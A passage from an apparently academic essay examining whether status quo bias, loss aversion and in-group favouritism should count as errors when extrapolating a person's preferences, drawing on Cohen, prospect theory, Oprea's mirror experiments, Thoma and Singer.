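Nebel uses a case called Traffic Genie to test whether a preference for the status quo is arbitrary because of how the status quo came about. A genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost. It will reverse the signs, give everyone vivid memories of driving on the right, and cause no extra accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left, and we may suppose that the left was originally chosen as if by coin toss. But if left-handed people had chosen it out of superstition, Parliament would still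 have no reason to keep it, so the coin toss doesn't explain why the preference seems arbitrary. It seems arbitrary because nothing about the left is worth keeping for its own sake, and that explanation isn't available on a purely desire-based theory.

### A reply from desires

Someone who grounds reasons in desires could ask what each person thinks of her own preference, rather than look for a general verdict. A member of Parliament may notice that she favours driving on the left only because people already do, and may not want that to influence her. The extrapolator can then correct her preference without claiming that the same preference would be an error in everyone. This also avoids Nebel's objection to special rules, because the correction comes from her own standards.

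Nebel mentions that another person might find it soothing to keep things as they are, or might want to continue a tradition that her ancestors started. A desire-based theory would have to leave her preference uncorrected. That seems acceptable for an extrapolation of what she wants, but two people with the same bias would then receive different corrections. This approach also relies on people's own judgments about the bias, and a fondness for the way they already think could influence those judgments.

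Desires can also supply a positive reason for keeping things. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that people become attached to things that are part of their lives, and that breaking an attachment is painful. We therefore have a reason to favour a thing someone is attached to over a similar thing nobody is attached to. This would explain why the bank customer's twenty years with the same staff might matter when the side of the road doesn't. But if the pain were the only reason, a genie could remove that reason by painlessly making her forget the staff, and many people would not want the genie to do this.

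### Keeping what is valuable

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen defends an unusual kind of conservatism, a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something of greater value could replace it. He says we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for the amount or type of value in it. He also argues more briefly that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything.

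If someone would let a great painting burn because a slightly better one would replace it, they care about the amount of beauty in the world but not about the painting. Under Cohen's principle, we have a reason to save the painting. As Nebel presents it, the principle also covers people, institutions and practices, and a much better replacement could outweigh the reason to save the original.

Nebel uses this principle to argue that status quo bias can be fully rational. He agrees that existing now isn't in itself a good feature of anything. But on Cohen's view there is a deeper reason to preserve valuable things, and it applies only to things that exist. Someone who responds to that reason will prefer the valuable things we have, and would have preferred different ones had those existed instead. Nebel's conclusion depends on Cohen's principle being true, and he offers no new argument for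 it.

If it is true, it can also help people pass the reversal test. Suppose a small rise in intelligence would bring benefits worth g, and a small fall would do harm worth g. Suppose also that either change would disrupt valuable ways of life, at a cost of c. Then

value of raising intelligence = g − c

value of lowering intelligence = −g − c.

If c is greater than g, both changes make things worse. The present level is then a local optimum because we are already there, and any move away from where we start brings the loss c. When Bostrom and Ord argue that local optima are rare, they assume that the value of each level doesn't depend on where we start.

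The double reversal test is still a difficulty for this defence. When the poison disappears, the rise in intelligence will disrupt the same ways of life, so it should also be worth g − c. A person who would welcome that rise apparently thinks g is greater than c. To keep opposing the treatment, she would have to say that a slow recovery is less disruptive, or that she had always objected to deliberate interference. Nebel says only that Cohen's principle gives her some reason to prefer the present level, and that the reasons for raising intelligence may outweigh it.

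Critics can accept Cohen's examples without accepting his principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that an old thing's history may be part of what makes it valuable. On that view, a new cathedral with finer stonework could be less valuable than the medieval one it would replace, so anyone trying to produce the most value should keep the old one. This explanation works for cathedrals but less well for a friend of only a few years, whose history would interest nobody else.

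To decide what belongs on the correction list, an extrapolator needs to know whether the person cares about particular things in the way Cohen describes, and would still do so after careful thought. Whether Cohen is right about value doesn't need to be settled. If the person does care in this way, and would continue to, preserving those things is among her final values. The extrapolator also needs to know how much she cares, and Cohen offers little help with that. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes a passage in which Cohen declines to say how far the truth he defends should give way to other truths that conflict with it.

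### Children, cars and unjust institutions

Nebel illustrates Cohen's idea with the biblical story of Job. God allows Satan to destroy Job's wealth and kill his children, and later gives him twice as many animals and ten more children. The extra animals might make up for the ones he lost, but the new children don't make up for the ones who died, and Job has reason to wish that his first children had lived.

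Job's story is an imperfect test, because the deaths were terrible for the children, whatever Job felt about them. Suppose instead that a mother could exchange her son for a boy who is slightly kinder and healthier, and both boys would be equally happy in their new homes. Most parents would refuse. If she had raised the other boy, she would have refused the opposite exchange. She prefers whichever child is already hers, as the students preferred whichever investment they already had, and learning more about the boys would not change that.

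Her preferences aren't inconsistent, because economists can describe her as having one ranking when she has raised the first boy and another when she has raised the second. No one could exploit her with a circle of trades, as with the shopper and his tea, because she would refuse the first exchange. But an extrapolator who hid from her which boy was hers would remove the love along with the bias.

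A randomly assigned car colour is very different, because the buyer has no history with the colour and hasn't even driven the car. If she would have picked silver and accepts red only because red was already filled in on the dealer's form, it is hard to see what she values about the red. She would probably agree that the form shouldn't influence her. Correcting her is reasonable, at least until she has owned the car long enough to grow fond of it.

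Unjust institutions are a harder case, because they often contain things worth keeping. Nebel mentions Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Cohen's principle gives no reason to preserve the slavery, because slavery has no value. If the two depend on each other, Nebel thinks that preventing injustice and harm usually matters more, though we may rightly regret what we lose.

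That answer relies on judging the institution from outside. The economist Amartya Sen describes people in bad situations who adapt their preferences to cope, such as a wife who comes to accept her husband's domination. Nebel replies that domination gives her reasons not to want it, whatever she currently prefers. An extrapolator that relies only on her desires can't appeal to those reasons. It can correct any false belief that she deserves no better, and it can ask what she would want if leaving were safe and affordable. Her answer might reveal that she had given up on alternatives. But if she still preferred to stay, the extrapolator would have to respect that preference or bring in a moral standard she doesn't share.

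### Removing part of the bias

An extrapolation that removed all attachment to existing things would recommend exchanging friends, homes and perhaps languages whenever something slightly better came along and the switch was easy enough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a German town that had to move because the government wanted to mine the coal beneath it. Planners suggested many layouts for the new town, but the residents chose one very like the winding streets of the old one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser see this as status quo bias and think the old layout was probably inefficient. But the residents were losing their town and may have wanted to keep what they could of their life there. Cohen's principle may not apply to the new streets, which would only be copies, but it could apply to the way of life they made possible.

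If extrapolation kept every attachment to what already exists, it would protect many arrangements that people don't care about. In a 1986 survey of members of an American pension scheme for teachers, only a third said that their original division of money between two funds had been an informed choice, and a quarter called it a guess. Almost all of them knew that they could change the division each year at no cost, but few had, and very few of those who hadn't could give a particular reason. An extrapolation that treated their inaction as a final value could preserve a guess and leave them poorer in retirement.

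An adviser can tell inertia from attachment by asking what the person would miss. The bank customer's adviser can show her the rates elsewhere and offer to handle the move. If she then can't think of anything she would miss, the adviser should move her account. If she would miss the staff who have known her for twenty years, that is a reason to leave it where it is, though perhaps only if staying costs her £30 a year rather than £3,000.

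## Whether loss aversion is an error

The bank customer may stay because the staff she would lose matter more to her than the lower charges she would gain. Many economists explain status quo bias this way. Changing anything means giving something up, so people who count losses more heavily than gains tend to keep what they have.

The loss weight is the number by which someone multiplies a loss before comparing it with a gain. Suppose a friend offers you an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100. If your loss weight is λ, the gamble scores

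½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100 = 75 − 50λ.

The bet scores +25 if losses have a weight of 1, so you accept it, but −25 if they have a weight of 2, so you refuse. At a weight of 1.5 it scores zero and you are indifferent.

The idea comes from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people value results as gains or losses from a reference point, not as amounts of total wealth, so a gamble's score depends on the reference point. Suppose someone has just handed you £100 and offers to swap it for an even chance of £250 or nothing. If you already think of the £100 as yours, this is the same gamble as before, and with a weight of 2 you refuse. If you don't yet think of it as yours, no possible result is a loss. The gamble scores 125 against 100 for the certain money, so you accept, even though the amounts you could end up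 with are the same in both cases.

### How much weight people give to losses

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss weight from 150 articles in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*. The mean was 1.955, and they put a 95% probability on the true value being between 1.820 and 2.102. Someone with the average weight would risk £100 on a coin toss only if she could win at least about £196.

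Most of the evidence for loss aversion comes from laboratory studies, usually of students, who may differ from other people. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,000 people representative of the US population and found that about half gave losses less weight than gains. In one question, people could accept or decline an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Leaving aside other attitudes to risk, anyone who accepts must give losses less than about 0.83 times the weight they give gains. In the representative sample, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of students who took a similar survey. Experts had predicted that 30% of the general population would accept.

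These people weren't simply fond of gambling, since only 39% of the same sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90. Guessing can't fully explain the result either, because guessers would accept about half the time. Chapman and colleagues suggest that many earlier studies missed this group because they never offered a gamble that loses money on average. The choices offered also seem to affect whether loss aversion appears at all. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists five studies with 2,001 people in which loss aversion didn't appear for small amounts when researchers presented gains and losses symmetrically.

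An extrapolator therefore shouldn't assume that any particular person has a weight of 2. If a weight of 2 is an error, a weight of 0.8 is presumably an error too, so setting everyone's weight to 1 would make about half of Americans more cautious. Raising the low weights might be more useful than lowering the high ones, because people with low weights were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a recent financial shock, and they had fewer financial assets.

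### Mugs and inertia

In experiments published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some people at random. *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* (Gal, 2006) reports that the owners wanted about $7 to part with a mug, but people without one would pay only about $3. Since chance decided who got a mug, the owners probably didn't like mugs more than the others did. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that losing a mug mattered more to people than gaining one.

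Gal thinks loss aversion isn't needed to explain this. On his account, people leave things as they are unless they have a motive to change them, and their preferences are often too vague to give them one. For example, people might find any sum between $3 and $7 neither clearly better nor clearly worse than a mug. An owner then has no motive to sell for less than $7, and a buyer has no motive to pay more than $3, even though neither gives losses extra weight.

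To separate the two explanations, Gal asked 110 undergraduates to imagine that they owned a quarter minted in Denver or in Philadelphia, and that they could easily swap it for one from the other city. More than 85% kept their coin. Nobody loses anything by swapping one quarter for another, so loss aversion doesn't predict this result, while inertia does.

The coins show that inertia exists, but not that it accounts for a gap of $4 between buyers and sellers. In an earlier study by Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes, people gave a range of prices instead of a single figure, to allow for their uncertainty. The whole range people would pay was usually well below the whole range they would accept. If vague preferences explained the gap, the two ranges should have overlapped. Gal answers that being unsure of your price isn't the same as having no clear preference between two things. That is fair, but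 he then needs another way to measure how vague people's preferences are. Inertia also doesn't easily explain the American survey, where most people gave up the status quo for a gamble that loses money on average.

The two explanations imply different advice. Suppose an adviser could sell an owner's mug for $5. If the owner values it at $7 because she would be losing it, the sale leaves her worse off. If Gal is right, the owner has no clear preference at that price, and the adviser can learn very little about what she wants from her refusal to sell.

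### Three readings of a refusal

Someone who really gives losses extra weight may do so for at least three reasons, any of which would lead her to refuse the gamble with your friend.

| Reading | Why she refuses | What an extrapolator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | She wants the best result overall, but is bad at judging what the gamble is worth | Use a weight of 1 and accept |
| Forecast of pain | She expects losing £100 to hurt much more than winning £150 would please her | Find out how much it would hurt, then decide |
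| Final concern | She cares about not losing what she has, apart from how it would feel | Keep her weight and refuse |

On the second reading, the correct weight depends on her actual feelings. If she expects the loss to hurt twice as much as an equal gain would please her, but it would hurt only 1.2 times as much, the gamble scores 75 − 60 = +15 and she should accept. If she is right about the pain, refusing is sensible and there is nothing to correct.

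The third reading treats not losing things as one of her final values. Some writers have called it illogical to value situations by what we gain or lose in them, and *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999) examines whether doing so conflicts with being rational. It is hard to call a widow illogical for refusing to sell her house for twice its price, but easier to make that charge about a choice involving £100 that someone has just handed you. If your choice depends on whether you have held the money long enough to think of it as yours, it's hard to see what you are trying to protect. An extrapolator who keeps the extra weight a person gives to losses must also decide what counts as hers, and should probably use a reference point that she would accept on reflection.

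Repeating the gamble helps to test for a miscalculation. Suppose your friend offers to toss the coin 100 times. On average you would win £2,500, and the chance of ending up with less than you started with is under 2%. Someone with a loss weight of 2 who judges each toss separately scores each one at −25 and refuses all 100. If she looks only at the final total, she accepts, because she is so unlikely to lose that the same weight hardly matters. Most people who saw both calculations would probably want to use the second for money. Someone who would suffer at every lost toss might still prefer the first.

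### Whether losses hurt as much as people expect

The psychologists Deborah Kermer, Erin Driver-Linn, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert tested the second reading in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006). In two studies, people predicted that losing in a gambling task would affect their feelings more than winning the same amount. When they gambled, losing upset them less than they had predicted. They had expected to dwell on their losses and hadn't realised how easily they would explain them away. Kermer and her colleagues concluded that the difference between losses and gains lies more in people's forecasts than in their experience.

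For someone who refuses small gambles only because she dreads losing, this is a good reason to lower her loss weight. She has a false belief about her own future feelings, and correcting it is much like telling Fred which box contains the diamond.

However, people may predict their reaction to losing a house more accurately than their reaction to losing a few dollars in a laboratory. Feelings are also a flawed measure of how much a loss matters. A mother who would recover from her son's death sooner than she expects isn't necessarily overestimating how much his life matters to her. People grieve because they have lost something they care about, and a faster recovery doesn't make the loss smaller. So the correction should apply only where the person wanted to avoid the loss because of the pain they expected.

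### Loss aversion without anything to lose

The best-known support for the miscalculation reading comes from an experiment in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024). Oprea described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the risky version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the riskless version, which he calls a mirror, it paid the average of all 100 boxes for certain. The boxes looked the same in both versions.

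To measure loss aversion, he used sets in which half the boxes contained a loss of $10 and the other half a gain of $X. People chose between this set and $0 as X rose in steps of $2. In the risky version, someone who accepts the set only when X is large may dislike losing $10. In the mirror, the set pays (X − 10) ÷ 2 for certain, so when X is 18 it pays $4. Anyone who chooses $0 instead gives up $4, and a dislike of losing can't explain that choice, because the set is certain to pay a gain.

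Yet people showed loss aversion in the mirrors too. In the main experiment, with 184 people online, the gambles gave loss weights between 1.5 and nearly 2, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors. The experiment also tested how people respond to probabilities. They valued a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than its average of $22.50, and they did the same in the mirrors, where there were no probabilities to misjudge. People who showed these patterns more strongly in the gambles also tended to do so in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Three quarters said they had used the same or a similar strategy in both.

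Making the arithmetic easier changed little. Oprea suspects that people can do the sums but avoid the effort of setting up the problem, and instead value the boxes by a rough impression. He concludes that these patterns are largely mistakes, that they are weak evidence of how much people dislike losing, and that policymakers should ignore them when estimating what is good for people.

That conclusion would make loss aversion a bias to correct, at least for gambles like these. But Oprea doesn't rule out that some people genuinely dislike losses. A fifth of the effect was missing from the mirrors, and that part might reflect such a dislike, or risk might make a problem harder to think about. When he tested students with stakes five times as high, loss aversion was only 54% as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, so a real preference could explain more of the effect among people who are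 trying harder.

### The dispute about the mirrors

In February 2025, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu circulated a re-analysis of Oprea's data, which Simonsohn summarised on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. They argue that the experiment mostly measured confusion. Before starting, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the boxes paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median person valued the mirrors correctly and the gambles as prospect theory predicts.

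The answers were also unusually incoherent. About 21% of participants valued a clearly worse set more highly, for example by preferring a 10% chance of $25 to a 90% chance, compared with about 3% who did something similar in earlier studies. Confusion can produce the same patterns, because someone who has lost track and picks a figure near the middle of the scale will overvalue a 10% chance and undervalue a 90% chance, whether or not the boxes involve risk.

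In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train people, who made fewer errors as they received feedback. He also objects to using the median. Even among people who made no errors in training, the mean valuation of the mirrors was wrong in every task, in the direction that prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of the deviations were in that direction, and people's errors in valuing the mirrors still predicted their choices in the gambles.

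Both sides can be right about the figures. Suppose that 55 people out of 100 value a mirror correctly, 34 err towards loss aversion and 11 err the other way. The median valuation is then correct, but the mean isn't. An extrapolator has to decide about individuals. This experiment gives some reason to think that the 34 have miscalculated, but no reason to think that the 55 have, if they understand the mirrors and still refuse the real gambles.

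Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, makes a different criticism. He accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns, but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception, such as how people judge temperature relative to what they are used to, so they would expect similar patterns without risk. They also never presented the patterns as rational, and wrote in 1979 that these departures from the standard theory must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

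So Wakker and Oprea disagree about prospect theory but agree that loss aversion of this kind is irrational. Wakker judges choices by expected utility theory, under which people should multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Many economists accept that standard, but an extrapolator would still have to find out whether the person does. Most people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment accepted rules of this kind and often changed choices that broke them, but Herweg and colleagues found that many people break such rules on purpose.

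Later experiments haven't settled how closely people's choices in the mirrors resemble their choices in the gambles. Oprea reports that Ferdinand Vieider found people treated the two almost identically in simple choices between two options. Wu also used simple choices but found large differences. Bernheim and colleagues traced most of the resemblance in their own tasks to confusion, but their gambles contained no losses, so this bears on loss aversion only indirectly. They also warn against using the pattern's appearance in a mirror to judge whether the mirror is a fair riskless copy, because that would assume the answer.

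In the American survey, Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which is also some evidence against the miscalculation reading. If loss aversion were only a failure to work out what a gamble is worth, we would expect better reasoners to show less of it. Oprea, by contrast, found that people who did badly on a test of careful reasoning showed the patterns more strongly. The two results may not conflict, because the studies used different tasks and samples, and Oprea's result combines loss aversion with errors about probabilities. But an extrapolator who treated every refusal of a gamble as poor reasoning would often be correcting the people who reason best.

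### Removing the loss weight and keeping the rest

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method in 2001 that would let an adviser correct people's choices without replacing their goals. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, explains and criticises it. The adviser first fits a later version of prospect theory to the person's choices. This divides her behaviour into three parts:

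- basic utilities, which score how good each result is for her
- a loss weight
- probability weights, which allow her to treat small chances as larger than they are, and large chances as smaller

The adviser then throws away both kinds of weight, puts the basic utilities into expected utility theory, and recommends whatever comes out best.

Suppose a patient's health scores 60 on a scale where 100 is full health. An operation gives her an even chance of rising to 100 or falling to 30, so she could gain 40 points or lose 30. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the operation scores 20 − 30 = −10 and she refuses it. If losses and gains count equally, it scores 20 − 15 = +5, and the method recommends surgery.

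This looks like what an extrapolator needs. Inconsistent choices don't by themselves show which of them to change, but here the person's own basic utilities seem to supply an answer. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also meant to correct only the loss aversion that varies with irrelevant changes in how a decision is described. If there are "intrinsic reasons" why a loss is more serious than a gain, they would count those reasons as part of the person's utility and keep them.

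#### Whether the remaining utilities measure her ends

Thoma assumes for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is the right standard and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she doubts that the basic utilities capture everything the patient cares about. People may also care about features of the gamble itself, such as its thrill, the anxiety of waiting, or the probability of not making a loss.

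Thoma imagines two people who make exactly the same choices, so the same model fits both equally well. One cares only about money, and the other also cares about the chance of avoiding a loss. Removing the loss weight might help the first person, but it would remove something the second values. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general version of this problem, which is that the same choices fit more than one division between values and errors. The exception for "intrinsic reasons" doesn't solve it, because the adviser would need to know which part of the loss weight is intrinsic. Thoma adds that anyone who says a genuine value can't depend on how someone describes a choice is already making a substantial assumption about people's ends.

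The basic utilities might not measure how much a person values each result. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has already eaten. He may still prefer 47 cookies for sure to an even chance of 100 or none, because he dislikes risk. Expected utility theory can describe this preference only by giving each extra cookie a lower utility than the last, although he doesn't value it less. His utilities then mix how much he values cookies with how he feels about risk, and prospect theory's utilities could mix the two as well. A few studies have found that prospect theory's utilities match people's direct ratings of how much they value riskless outcomes. That is encouraging, but the studies covered a limited range of gambles, and one that Thoma describes used only gambles with two results, both gains.

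#### Whether there is only one sensible attitude to risk

Thoma's second objection applies even if the basic utilities are accurate. The Cookie Monster has a cousin, Cookie Aficionado, who also values all cookies equally but prefers the gamble to the 47 certain cookies. The Cookie Monster would take the gamble only if the certain number fell below 45, whereas Cookie Aficionado would take it if the number fell below 50. Thoma thinks neither is making a mistake, because they have the same ends and pursue them with different amounts of caution.

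The method would give both of them the gamble, because it always maximises the average of the basic utilities. It also recommends the operation to the patient however much risk she is willing to take with her health. It assumes that all her caution came from errors. Expected utility theory doesn't require this assumption, since it allows people to be cautious as long as they are consistent about it.

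Thoma prefers to find the consistent set of preferences closest to the person's actual choices. For a cautious patient, this might still mean refusing the operation. This correction is more respectful, but it can go wrong when someone is cautious about small sums. Suppose an expected utility model has to reproduce your refusal of the gamble to win £150 or lose £100, and your caution about a given gamble doesn't change as you become richer. The model then implies that you would also refuse an even chance of losing £220 or winning a billion pounds. Hardly anyone would refuse that, so an adviser using the closest model must overrule some of your choices. Which ones will depend on how many small and large gambles the adviser happened to observe.

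Thoma writes about policymakers who can't talk to each person they affect. She points out that asking people how they would like to make their choices consistent would largely remove the need to decide for them. An extrapolator can at least try to work out what the patient would answer. It could show her the calculations for the operation with and without the extra weight on losses, and ask whether she would want that weight to count. If she says she would rather keep the health she has than gamble with it, the method gives no reason to overrule her.

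### Harming people and failing to help them

The losses discussed so far fall on the person who makes the choice. In *Philosophical Intuitions and Psychological Theory* (1998), the philosopher Tamara Horowitz argued that loss aversion may also explain why people think harming someone is worse than not helping them. If she is right, an extrapolator who removed loss aversion could also remove the distinction between harming and not helping, which is central to ordinary morality.

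Horowitz discussed two cases by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In the first, you can save either five people from drowning or one person drowning somewhere else. Nearly everyone thinks you may save the five. In the second, you can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road, which would kill him. Most people think you may not. Quinn took these judgements as support for a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. Horowitz replied that people may see the trapped man's death as a loss, because he will live if you do nothing, and saving the five as a gain, because they will otherwise die. Prospect theory predicts that people will give the loss extra weight. If this is why they judge the cases differently, she argued, their judgements don't support the moral distinction.

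The usual loss weight isn't large enough to produce this result. If each life counts as 1 and losses are weighted by 2, the man's death counts as 2 and the lives saved count as 5, so we would expect people to approve of driving over him. For them to disapprove, the weight would have to be more than 5, or somewhat less if each further life saved counts for less than the one before. People might give losses much more weight when lives are at stake than when money is, but the experiments with money and mugs don't show that they do.

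Frances Kamm replied in the same year in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, arguing that the difference between harming and not aiding isn't the same as the difference between a loss and a missed gain. We can fail to help someone who is about to lose what he has, and we can harm someone by stopping him from getting something. Suppose you see the wind blowing a stranger's £100 into a river and don't bother to catch it. Now suppose you take £100 out of an envelope that his aunt has posted to him as a surprise. Most people would think that taking the money was much worse, although loss aversion would lead us to expect the opposite, since the stranger suffers a loss in the first case and only misses a gain in the second.

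Kamm offers another explanation of why killing is worse than letting die. A person you let die loses only the life he would have had through your help. The trapped man would have gone on living without your help, and by killing him you would take that life from him. People could give and defend this moral reason without mentioning a reference point.

Horowitz's supporters could say that reference points depend on what people expect, so the stranger's £100 already counted as lost and the aunt's gift already counted as his. That would fit the cases, but they would then need a way to find the reference point without first asking who is harming whom. Otherwise, the moral distinction would explain the supposed bias.

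Horowitz's psychological explanation, even if correct, would not show that the distinction is a mistake. Someone may give a loss extra weight because she thinks people have a special claim to what is already theirs, most clearly their lives. An extrapolator that corrects how she weighs losses in small bets has no reason to apply the same correction here. It would have to ask whether she still objects to driving over the trapped man after hearing Horowitz's explanation, and she may well say that she does.

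## Whether in-group favouritism is an error

Everyone in Quinn's cases is a stranger to the rescuer. Suppose instead that the person drowning alone is her daughter. Most people would forgive her for saving the daughter and leaving the other five, and some would think less of her if she hesitated. Favouring one's own child is the strongest form of in-group favouritism, which also extends to friends, neighbours, compatriots and teammates.

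The bird donor may have failed to take in a number, and someone who refuses a good bet may have misjudged its value, but the mother needn't have made either mistake. She can know that each of the five has parents who love them just as much, and her choices can be consistent. If she counts her daughter's life as ten and every other life as one in every choice, nobody could exploit her with a circle of trades. An extrapolator who calls her preference an error must therefore appeal to a norm of impartiality and explain why it applies to her. People accept that norm for judges and referees but disagree about whether it applies to parents, voters or people giving to charity.

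### Favouring strangers on the same team

Psychologists have found favouritism in cases where it is much harder to defend. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) set up groups whose members had nothing to gain by favouring their own side and no existing quarrel with the other. The participants were schoolboys aged 14 and 15, according to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*. In one version, the researchers told the boys they were being grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys. He knew which group each was in but not who they were, and he never awarded points to himself.

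In one set of options, each boy could choose anything from 7 points for a member of his own group and 1 for a member of the other, through 13 each, to 19 for his own group's member and 25 for the other's. The last option gave his own group the most points and also had the highest total. But the strongest influence on the boys' choices was a wish to put their own group ahead, even if it ended up with fewer points. Tajfel and Turner (1979) later cited these experiments as evidence that groups can discriminate without open conflict between them.

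*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with an insider would be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations when one person divided money and the other had no say, and 0.42 when each person's payoff depended on what the other did.

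Evidence suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect insiders to cooperate in return. For example, favouritism was stronger in studies where both people knew which group the other belonged to. If expectations explain part of the favouritism, that part could be mistaken, because the expectations could be wrong. But *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of economic games, describes it as unclear how much favouritism comes from caring more about insiders and how much from beliefs about how they will behave.

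In-group favouritism is widespread. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, assigned 1,850 people to groups using a colour identification task, then had them compete against an outsider for a bonus. Afterwards, they could give up a little money so that someone else gained a larger amount. The odds of doing so were about 4.6 times as high when the other person was an insider. At those odds, someone who is generous to outsiders 20% of the time would be generous to insiders about 53% of the time. Favouritism appeared in all 20 countries, though the competition may have made it stronger. Generous people discriminated more than selfish people, so favouritism isn't simply selfishness.

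Still, an extrapolator shouldn't assume that everyone favours their own group. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* describes a game in a mentoring programme in which 68% of people treated members of their own centre and another centre alike, 16% favoured their own centre, and 16% favoured the other.

Most people would probably agree that a boy who likes Klee has no special claim on other boys who like Klee. But it doesn't follow that the mother is wrong to think her daughter has a special claim on her. Someone who cries at advertisements isn't therefore mistaken to cry at funerals, and favouritism may likewise be an error in the first case but not the second.

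### Singer's expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer gives the best-known argument for widening our concern in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People who live together have to justify what they do to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they look for reasons that others could accept. Someone who reasons this way comes to see her own interests as no more important than the similar interests of other people. By the same reasoning, her group's interests are no more important than the similar interests of other groups. If she is consistent, Singer argues, she will extend her concern to all human beings and eventually to every animal that can suffer.

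The difficult step is from "no more important" to "no more reason for me to care". The mother can agree that her daughter's life is no more important than any other child's, and still think that, as the girl's mother, she has more reason to save her. If she accepts that every other parent has the same kind of reason to save their own child, she is applying a general principle consistently.

Singer's answer, as Thomas Nagel explains in a review for The New York Review of Books, draws on R. M. Hare's idea that someone making a moral judgement must ask what she would want in the position of each person affected, and then weigh all those wishes by their strength. If the mother imagines being each of the five, and each of their parents, she will probably conclude that she ought to save the five. But on Hare's account, reason doesn't require her to make moral judgements at all. Singer has written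 that giving money to people in great need "is not rationally required". He later changed his view, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) argue in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* that reason does support impartiality.

Nagel thinks the appeal to reason fits Singer's arguments better. Some people become vegetarians or give large sums to charity because Singer has convinced them that their concern was inconsistent, and Nagel thinks that reasoning has changed what they want. An extrapolation that improved these people's reasoning might well widen their concern. To widen the concern of people who understand the argument but aren't moved by it, the extrapolator would have to assume that Singer is right about what reason requires.

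Singer thinks people generally do more good by giving priority to those they love, because close relationships are among the greatest sources of happiness and would suffer if people constantly calculated what was best for everyone. But he doesn't think this justifies parents buying luxuries for their children while others lack basic necessities.

### Whether thinking widens concern in practice

If Singer is right about the effect of reasoning, we might expect people's concern to widen as they grow up. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that it often narrows. In one study, children aged five to ten heard stories about a child who had fallen or was hungry. In Germany and the United States, younger children thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to help, while older children thought that only parents did. In Uganda,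 older children were more likely than younger ones to say that friends and strangers had to help, so culture seems to matter a great deal.

This finding fits poorly with the idea that children start out caring only about their own families and reason their way outwards. It doesn't refute Singer's argument, because Marshall and colleagues didn't examine the effect of reasoning, and older children may learn narrower norms from the adults around them. The researchers also warn that the pattern may not hold for race or gender.

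A more direct test is to ask adults to reflect. *A conditional threat-regulation model* (Tadmor, Chao and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people wrote about a crisis they were living through or about something unrelated, such as a visit to the dentist. The participants were 75 Jewish-Israeli students during the fighting of 2014, 124 students in Hong Kong during the unrest later that year, and 415 white Americans early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers then measured prejudice against groups that people associated with the crisis, and scored how far each essay recognised several points of view and connected them.

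Among people with a lot of experience of other cultures, thinking carefully about the crisis led to more complex essays, and people who wrote more complex essays were less prejudiced. But the experiments can't show that the complexity reduced prejudice. Among people with little such experience, writing about the crisis increased prejudice in two of the three experiments. They may have brooded on the threat instead of considering other points of view.

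An extrapolator that gives people more time to think could therefore make some of them more hostile, unless it also gives them whatever the more experienced participants had that the others lacked. But these experiments measured stereotypes and negative attitudes, so they don't show whether a mother would become less partial to her daughter if she thought about it longer.

Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found that when people treated moral concern as a fixed amount to divide up, appeals on behalf of future generations moved some of it away from members of their own group. An extrapolator might report that a person's concern had widened when some of it had moved away from her family.

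### Relationships and the extra thought

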